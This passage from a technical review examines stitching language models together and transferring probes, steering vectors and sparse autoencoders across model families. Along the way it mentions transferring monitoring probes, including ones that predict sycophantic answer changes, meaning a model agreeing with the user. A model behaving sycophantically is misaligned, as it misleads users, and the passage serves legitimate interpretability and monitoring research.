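The first is that the translated vector apparently went straight to the back model's output head, since they describe generating text through that head and mention no further layers. If so, even a perfect map would have failed, because a vector identical to Llama's own state after layer 16 would still need processing by Llama's last 16 layers. In the experiment by Kotama and colleagues, applying Pythia's own output head to its state after nine layers gave predictions barely better than guessing.

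The scoring makes such a failure look more extreme. The early exits are tested on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores about 25%. Gorbett and Jana had the model write its answer, so a model that outputs fragments of rare words scores 0%.

The fall from 58% to 0% for Llama → Qwen fits this reading. If Qwen's last layer had processed the translated vector, moving the join back by one layer should not have mattered so much. Skipping that layer could explain the fall, because last layers often change the stream a great deal. Gorbett and Jana suggest that mapping from a wider stream to a narrower one loses information, but the map after the last layer narrows the stream by just as much and works.

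The second detail is the residual of the fit, which they report as near 10⁻¹² at every depth. They describe the middle layers as fitting the training pairs to machine precision. A linear map with 3,584 inputs and a constant can match at most 3,585 arbitrary pairs exactly, and they had 1.55 million. In their trial with another pair of models, the training loss was above 1.4. The reported residual is therefore almost certainly the solver's numerical error, which measures how accurately the computer solved the ridge-regression equations. That error can be this small even if the best linear map predicts poorly. The table shows what the 0% scores would mean in each case.

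| | The residual is a solver error | The residual is a fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| The vector went straight to the output head | The score cannot show whether the middle layers are compatible | The translation was perfect, but the head could not use a middle state |
| The vector went through the remaining layers | The affine maps failed at these depths | The results conflict, because exact vectors would give the back model's own answers |

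The top left case fits the description best. It removes the conflict with the other experiments, because the sweep then never tested whether later layers can use a translated vector. Passing Llama's own middle states directly to Llama's head would be a simple control that would settle much of this. If those states also score 0%, the zeros have nothing to do with translation.

### Llama, Gemma and Qwen

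Tedeschini's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, runs the layers that remain after each join. It joins Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-3B, and both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 2 2B. Each join is at 70% to 80% of the models' depth.

These models have different tokenizers, so the same token position can correspond to different text in each model. If the front model has one token for "milestone" and the back model has "mile" and "stone", the back model's sequence is one token longer, and every later target is off by one position. Tedeschini avoided this by selecting text instead of pairing tokens. He cut a collection of web pages into sequences of 32 tokens and kept only those that both tokenizers split in the same way, which removed 30% to 40% of the sequences.

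The connector uses two sparse autoencoders, one trained on each model's residual stream at the joining layer. The front model's encoder turns its stream into feature activations, an affine layer maps these to activations of the back model's features, and the back model's decoder turns the result into a stream vector. Stitching trains only the affine layer, using next-token loss. Tedeschini chose this design to separate concepts from the tokenizer, hypothesizing that two models' concepts differ only by an affine map.

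The design is less restrictive than that suggests. The front model's encoder ends with a function that replaces negative values with 0 (ReLU), while everything after it is affine. The whole connector is therefore

T(h) = M · ReLU(E h + c) + b

which is a neural network with one hidden layer. For Llama, that layer has 32,768 features, eight times the width of the stream. The thesis accepts an autoencoder if up to a fifth of its features are active on average, which would be about 6,550, more than the stream has dimensions. So many active features put little pressure on the autoencoder to isolate separate concepts.

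A second version, the one-block stitch, has the same structure but trains the encoder, the affine layer and the decoder together from the start. Each cell in the table gives the results for the autoencoder stitch, the one-block stitch and the back model alone, in that order.

| Front → back | Loss | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 3.26 / 3.23 / 2.23 | 65.3 / 66.0 / 70.8 | 42.2 / 34.7 / 63.7 |
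| Llama-3-8B → Gemma 2 2B | 3.27 / 3.14 / 2.42 | 37.5 / 38.8 / 54.1 | 28.3 / 56.2 / 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma 2 2B | 3.26 / 3.23 / 2.42 | 33.7 / 35.2 / 54.1 | 24.6 / 19.4 / 51.6 |

The front models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, have losses of 2.19 and 2.20 on their own. At a loss of 3.26, the stitched models have 2.3 to 2.8 times the perplexity of their back models.

Tedeschini points out that these losses, 35% to 46% above the back model's, are comparable to those of small-to-large stitches within one family. But here the larger model comes first, and the large-to-small stitches within one family, described earlier, raised the loss much less, even though their maps were not trained on next-token loss. Crossing families therefore seems to add substantially to the loss, though part of the increase may come from the thesis's small training set, at most about 11.5 million tokens per pass.

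Tedeschini concludes from the one-block stitch's small advantage that an affine map is nearly enough. The comparison can't show this, because both versions contain the same nonlinear step. A purely affine stitch trained on the same text would test the claim.

On ordinary, unfiltered text, the losses of these stitches rose to between 10.4 and 11.4, close to the loss of about 12 from uniform guessing. The scoring is probably more responsible for this than the connector. If the targets have slipped by a position, a model that confidently predicts the right word scores very poorly. Stitches trained on unfiltered text had losses of 4.5 to 7.3 on it, perhaps because they had learned to spread probability over more words.

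The same problem may explain the HellaSwag results. All three pairs have nearly the same loss on filtered text, but Llama → Qwen drops only about 5 points on HellaSwag, while the Gemma pairs drop 15 to 20. For stitched models with two tokenizers, Tedeschini scores each ending against the back model's tokens and truncates the longer of the two token sequences. This does little harm if the tokenizers mostly agree, as those of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 do because they share an origin. Tedeschini instead attributes the smaller drop to the strength of Qwen2.5-3B as a back model.

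MMLU avoids the problem because all the tokenizers encode each answer letter as a single token, but the results are erratic. The one-block version doubles the score of one Llama pair and lowers that of the other. The best result, 56.2%, is above Gemma's own score but below Llama's 62.5%. Llama may already have chosen the answer before the join, in which case Gemma's last layers only have to pass on one of four letters.

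Tedeschini also gave Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma 2 2B nine English prompts in which one word was Chinese. Given "I use my [car] to", with "car" in Chinese, the model continued with "drive". Tedeschini interprets such cases as a sign that the translation works on concepts. The result is plausible, because Qwen handles Chinese well and most of its layers run before the translation. However, Tedeschini did not test the prompts with the Chinese word removed, and the English words alone would suggest some of the continuations.

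### Decoding with the wrong tokenizer

The thesis's strangest result came from a configuration error. A model's output head scores numbered tokens, and the tokenizer turns the numbers into text. Tedeschini accidentally used the front model's tokenizer to interpret the back model's output. Suppose token 500 stands for "dog" in Llama, the front model, and "blue" in Gemma, the back model. When the next word was "dog", the stitch was trained to make Gemma give a high score to token 500, which is Gemma's token for "blue".

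To a surprising degree, the stitch learns to make Gemma predict the wrong words in a systematic way. Otherwise, the output should be nonsense. The models scored 34% to 49% on HellaSwag, and Llama → Qwen reached 50.6% on MMLU, higher than with the correct tokenizer. Given "Italy is the", it continued with "11th largest economy in the world and the 6th largest in Europe". Another prompt ended in broken web code, and some runs crashed because the back model produced a token ID that the front model's tokenizer does not have.

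Part of this surprising result has simple explanations. Using one tokenizer keeps the targets aligned, which makes both training and scoring easier. The vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also come from the same OpenAI list, so some of their tokens may have the same IDs. Shared IDs can't explain the result for Llama → Gemma, which scored 44.1% on HellaSwag with the wrong tokenizer and 38.8% with the right one.

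The result is more naturally explained by the flexibility of the connector than by what Tedeschini suggests, which is that the models' meanings are so well aligned that one can work with the other's vocabulary. If a connector can make Gemma's "blue" stand for "dog", its success is no evidence that the vectors passed between the two models represent the same thing in both.

Plots of the hidden states support this view. The stitched vectors formed a compact cluster, separate from the vectors that the back model normally produces for the same tokens, and the two groups converged only towards the last layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspected something similar in image networks. But with the wrong tokenizer, the stitch has to avoid the normal vectors because they would lead to the back model's own token numbers, so the same plots for stitches trained with the correct tokenizer would be more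 informative.

### Stitches that work between unrelated models

Smith and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch like the one the wrong tokenizer had caused by accident. They cut a digit-recognition network in two and rejoined the halves with a stitch trained on shifted labels, so that a 0 counted as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. With the stitch in the later layers, accuracy was as good as the original network's.

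Other experiments used front and back networks with no shared content. A front network trained only on patches of colour, joined to a back network trained only on grey digits, sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every join. The researchers also replaced the front network with artificial data, made from one random vector per class plus noise. A network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, sorted these vectors with 96.6% to 100% accuracy when they were stitched in at the four later joins, and under 5% at the two earliest. The same network's accuracy on ImageNet photos is 76.1%.

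Smith and colleagues think such stitches work because the classes form separate clusters. An affine map with n inputs can send up to n + 1 points in general position anywhere, so it can move ten clusters to ten places that the back network assigns to different classes. When they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap, accuracy fell. They also stress that not everything can be stitched to everything.

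The objection is stronger for MMLU, where choosing one of four letters is close to the ten-class case, than for next-token prediction. To predict text, the back model must distinguish far more contexts than an affine map can place freely, so it is harder to get a low next-token loss by moving clusters around. The objection applies most strongly to the thesis's connectors, because they are nonlinear and learn from next-token loss.

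Kotama and colleagues reply that their adapter never trains on the task, and that even an affine map, which has little capacity, predicts about half of the other model's variance. They concede that Smith and colleagues also got apparent matches without training on a task. Smith and colleagues connected the encoder of a network that reconstructs pictures of clothes to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits, and trained the stitch to match the two networks' internal codes. The stitched network turned pictures of clothes into digit-like images.

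For the clothes and digits, an algorithm chose the pairs of vectors that made the codes match best, whereas for RWKV and Pythia the text determines the pairs. The affine map between RWKV and Pythia also has to predict vectors for tokens it has not seen, which would not be possible if the clusters were arbitrary. The reply is therefore convincing evidence that the two streams carry linearly related information.

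It does not show what that information is. Kotama and colleagues say they have not separated meaning from vocabulary, position and syntax. A baseline that predicts the target vector from only the current token and its position would show how much of the R² of about 0.5 depends on other information.

*Linear operators between language model families*, a collection of fitted maps, gives a partial answer for another pair, Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2. Separate linear maps for each layer reach an R² of 0.556, a single map for all layers reaches 0.437, and a control with random weights reaches 0.039. If the control randomized the front model, token identity probably explains little of the match, because even an untrained model's residual stream carries some information about the current token.

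*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) attributes the misleading successes to the fact that ordinary stitching ignores which input changes leave each model's representation the same. For example, changing the digit doesn't affect a colour network's representation, and changing the colour doesn't affect a digit network's. For language models, one could insert a negation or swap two names in a sentence, then check whether the translated vector changes in the same way as the back model's own vector.

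## Moving probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models

A stitched model's loss is averaged over many tokens, so it can be moderate even if the stitch has lost a specific piece of information, such as whether a text is in Greek. Interpretability tools depend on such information. A probe reads one property from the residual stream, a steering vector changes one behaviour, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the stream into thousands of features. Moving these tools to another model tests whether individual directions keep their role.

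### Reading a direction and writing one

A linear probe scores a stream vector h by its dot product with a direction w. To use model A's probe on model B, we first translate B's vector into A's coordinates:

w · T↓(h_B) = w · (P↓h_B + b↓) = (P↓ᵀw) · h_B + w · b↓

The probe for B is therefore P↓ᵀw, and the last term only shifts the threshold. A steering vector v is a change to the stream, so it takes the upward map, and the constant cancels:

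T↑(h_A + v) − T↑(h_A) = P↑v

Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A but doubles the first, so that (x, y) becomes (2x, y). In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the score x + y. Getting the same score in B requires the probe (0.5, 1). As a steering vector in A, (1, 1) adds 1 to both numbers, and the same change in B requires (2, 1). The probe and steering vector have the same direction in A but different directions in B, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the map from A to B were a rotation, they would also have the same direction in B.

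Some map is necessary even between models of equal width and depth. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) copied probes directly between two such models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the average AUROC on trivia questions was 48.0%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. When the probes instead received each vector's similarities to 300 reference inputs, the average was 94.0%.

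### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

An SAE computes

SAE(h) = D σ(Eh + c) + d

Each row of E detects one feature, σ sets most of the results to zero, and each column of D is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction. Chen and colleagues move an SAE from the smaller model A to the larger model B by translating B's vector down, applying the SAE and translating the result back up:

T↑(SAE(T↓(h_B))) = P↑(D σ(E(P↓h_B + b↓) + c) + d) + b↑

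= (P↑D) σ((EP↓)h_B + (Eb↓ + c)) + (P↑d + b↑)

The second line is also an SAE, but with B's width. The rows that detect features are moved in the same way as probes, and the columns that write features to the stream are moved in the same way as steering vectors. σ is unchanged because it acts on the features rather than the residual stream.

The table shows how well these SAEs work before any further training. Added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the residual stream. The round-trip results come from the stitching section above, where the stream is translated down and back up without an SAE.

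| Pair | Unexplained variance, original → moved | Added loss, original SAE | Added loss, round trip | Added loss, moved SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The moved SAEs are better than random ones but much worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. If the SAE's error and the round trip's error added up, the totals would be 0.51, 0.12 and 0.80. Gemma's actual error is close to its total, but Pythia's is about four times worse and GPT-2's eight times worse. In those two pairs, most of the error probably arises because the larger model's translated vectors differ from those the SAE was trained on. As with the stitches, the rank limit can explain only a small part.

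A moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE with random starting weights. This figure includes the computation for the stitch, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not for the small model's SAE. Training that SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ saved by halving a full run on the larger model (1.2 × 10¹⁷). The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the small SAE or wants it anyway. For SAEs with few features, the stitch alone takes more computation than the method saves.

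### Probes and language steering within a family

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight classification datasets. Each probe used the 1 to 50 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Without retraining, the probes beat random features on most datasets but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. After retraining on the same features in the larger model, they performed almost as well as probes on that model's native SAE. The features evidently still carried the information, but the old weights didn't combine them correctly. Probes on the full residual stream transferred better, with average accuracy close to that of native probes.

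For steering, they took the average difference between activations on English text and on its translation, and used it to make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in the language of the translation. The table gives the percentage of 163 responses that were in the intended language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
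| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Average of all 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The moved vectors did far better than the 9B model's own vectors in French and Italian, probably because the 9B model's own vectors failed for a technical reason. They scored 9% or less in nine languages, which are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro). The languages have little else in common, but a fault in one batch of runs would produce this pattern. The vectors' directions seem sound, since the 9B model's French vector worked in the 2B model. In the other 11 languages, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 54% and the moved ones 18%, so transfer to the larger model was less successful than the overall averages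 suggest.

Languages more common in OpenWebText, the stitch's training data, transferred better. A map fitted to minimize average squared error may not preserve directions that matter only in rare text, because they contribute little to that average. Refitting the map on multilingual text would show whether the models lack a shared direction for Czech or the map failed to preserve it.

### Structural and semantic features

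To find out which SAE features are preserved when transferred between models, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the amount its direction raises the score of the actual next token. They then correlated this product between the two models over many tokens. A high correlation means the feature is active on the same tokens and affects the prediction in the same way.

They also divided the features into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the subject matter. Features active in the original and all five rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The rest, such as one for concepts in geometry, counted as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly evenly, while semantic features mostly transferred either well or badly. Chen and colleagues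 suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings.

Frequency could explain part of this pattern. A feature active in a random 95% of sentences has a 74% chance of appearing in all six versions, but one active in half of them has only a 1.6% chance. The structural group therefore contains many common features, and Chen and colleagues note that squared error favours these. Comparing structural and semantic features of equal frequency would separate the two explanations.

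A feature moved to another model can keep its original role and gain a new one. One GPT-2 small feature makes a later head attend more to the first token, which largely switches that head off. After the move to GPT-2 medium, the feature still did this to one head, but it made another more active by reducing its attention to the first token. The move preserved the feature's direction, but the larger model has different heads that respond to it.

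### Why models might share directions

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data have affinely related residual streams at suitable layers. They imagine a universal vector u that contains all the features useful for predicting the data. Each model keeps a linear projection of it:

h_A = S_A u + b_A and h_B = S_B u + b_B

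If u could be fully recovered from h_A, a second linear step would give h_B, but S_A discards part of u because it has fewer outputs than u has dimensions. Suppose the universal features are x, y and z, and A keeps x and y while B keeps y and z. A map from A to B can then transfer y but can only estimate z. On this argument, the match should be partial, which fits Vitenko's finding that an affine map explains about half of the variance between Qwen3 models.

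As evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 16,384 feature directions of a Gemma 2 9B SAE to those of a 2B SAE, and they consider the error of about 114 low. However, if each direction has norm 1, as is usual in SAEs, the full set has norm √16,384 = 128. A map with 3,584 inputs would then fit an unrelated set with an error of 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384), or about 113, so the reported error is about what chance would give. The random matrices in their comparison had much larger errors, perhaps only because their entries were larger. The order of features in separately trained SAEs is arbitrary, so a poor fit would not count against the hypothesis either.

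The steering experiments are better evidence. Directions from Gemma 2 2B for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French had the intended effects in the 9B model. On multiple-choice questions, the 9B model's answers under its own vectors and under moved ones were highly correlated. But this correlation was calculated across questions, and the model would give many of the same answers without any steering. Correlating the changes each vector causes would be a stricter test.

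Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between models with a map they fitted without running either model. They first compared the angles between 20,000 token vectors in models of the same family. The angles were similar across most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, but much less so in Gemma 2. They then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map between the output heads of two models, and applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers. In most cases, the moved vectors affected Llama-3-8B much as its own vectors did. Moved vectors also reduced toxic language in GPT-2 about as well as its own vectors did.

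Lee and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections. Adding a token's output-head row to the stream raises that token's score, and part of the addition reaches the end of the model even if it is made at a middle layer. The method should therefore work best for behaviours closely tied to particular words. It also treats output-head rows, which read the stream as probes do, as if they transferred between models in the same way as steering vectors. This is exact only when the map between the models is a rotation.

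The Llama models are a favourable case, because Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by pruning an 8B model. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also found that an affine map worked about as well as a nonlinear one between two small Llama models but did much worse between two Qwen models.

### Moving tools between families

Probes can also move between model families. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) moved probes between 30 ordered pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using a rotation fitted to 600 unlabelled sentences. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the native probes' advantage over chance.

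Probes for a model's own behaviour did worse, such as those predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. A simple probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, had an AUROC of 0.78 natively and 0.71 after the move. A logistic-regression probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because the models change their answers on different prompts, so a probe that perfectly predicts one model's behaviour can be wrong about another's, which no map can correct.

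Maps that fitted the sentences better than a rotation did were worse at moving the probes. Alpman and Altun explain that the more flexible maps shrink some directions more than others, which distorts the probe. A higher R² therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will work better after it is moved.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They adjusted the steering strength so that every vector disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. Moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' advantage over chance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 cases, though only three cases met the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear verdict.

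Even within one model, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered the model towards it. A probe can rely on anything that correlates with the concept, but a steering vector works only if later layers respond to it. If a probe transfers successfully to another model, that is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding steering vector will work there too.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* leaves the tool in its own model and translates the other model's activations. MATCHA, the paper's learned map, improved the transfer of a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions:

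| Sizes of the two models | AUROC, layers matched by relative depth | AUROC, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.664 | 0.693 |

These scores are modest, since 0.5 is chance. There is no native probe for comparison, so they show which map is better but not how much of the original performance is preserved. MATCHA also transferred a steering intervention more effectively than the other maps on three safety datasets.

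In a less encouraging informal test, posted on a forum in 2026, probes worked well when moved between two Llama models but weakly and inconsistently when moved from Gemma to Qwen, where some barely beat chance. The models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters and the test covered one pair across families, so it doesn't outweigh Alpman and Altun's results on 30 pairs. It does show that success depends on the models and on how researchers fit the map between them.

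### Why one direction can move when a whole state cannot

In the failed Pythia experiment described earlier, Zhang and Xin inserted translated vectors from the 160M model into the 410M model at several strengths. The 410M model answered 8.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly without the vectors.

| What the 410M model received | Correct answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
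| Its own vector plus 0.01 times the translated one | 9.3% | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.3) |
| A blend with 30% translated | 4.9% | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| The translated vector alone | 0.3% | −8.6 (−10.2 to −7.0) |
| Zeros | 0.3% | −8.6 (−11.6 to −6.1) |
| Text written by the 160M model, plus the question | 8.3% | −0.5 (−4.3 to +3.3) |

The first row is weak evidence of whether the translated vectors are useful, because at that strength the added vector is at most about 1% as long as the model's own. Both models had also read the full question, so the smaller one had little to add. Giving only the smaller model the necessary facts would be a better test of communication. Full replacement clearly does damage, but Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to one pair of models, one depth and one kind of task, in a model that rarely answers correctly anyway.

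The size of the error explains much of the difference between full replacement and steering. Full replacement introduces an error at every token, calculated earlier as about 16 or 23% of the vector's length. Steering keeps the model's own vector and adds only a translated change. If that change has length 7 and a relative error of 23%, the error has length 1.6 or so. Steering also leaves the massive activations at the first token at their normal values, unless the steering vector has large values in those dimensions.

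A probe tolerates even more error, because only the error along its own direction affects the score. If an error of 16 is spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, the part along any one direction is typically 16/√1,024, or 0.5. No later layers process the result, so they can't amplify the error. Moving an SAE falls between these cases, because the reconstruction needs thousands of directions to be right at once.

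Alpman and Altun saw the same contrast in preliminary tests, in which inserting rotated states into a running model failed the criteria they had set in advance. But full states can sometimes be transferred. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a single rotation to transfer factual concepts, such as a country whose capital the model had to name, from an English model to models trained on five other languages. The transplanted states pushed the answer in the intended direction in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% when the states came from the same model. That experiment replaced only the states for the concept, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced the states of the whole prompt.

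### Reusing a tool on a new model

Moving a probe makes most sense when its training data is no longer available, and Alpman and Altun recommend retraining if the original texts still exist. In their tests, a moved probe did about as well as one trained directly on the new model with 4 or fewer labelled examples for unsafe requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for the difficulty of mathematics problems. Anyone who can label a few dozen examples may therefore do as well by training a new probe.

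A moved probe needs a new threshold. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the old threshold still works. The new threshold should be set on harmless text similar to the text the probe will be used on. When Alpman and Altun set it on harmless prompts from a different dataset, false alarms rose. For behaviours such as sycophancy or hallucination, the test labels must describe the new model's behaviour, because the old model makes different mistakes.

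A steering vector moved to another model needs its strength reset and its side effects measured on unrelated text. A random vector with the same side effects is a useful control, because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes. The Gemma results also show that success in one language does little to predict success in another, so each behaviour needs its own test.

A transferred SAE needs further training before its reconstructions can replace the residual stream. Its feature descriptions also need to be checked against the texts that activate each feature in the new model and the effect of removing that feature. Semantic features need the most attention because they are the most likely to have changed or disappeared. Every check should include chat markers and rare languages, because a map fitted to ordinary web text may translate them badly.
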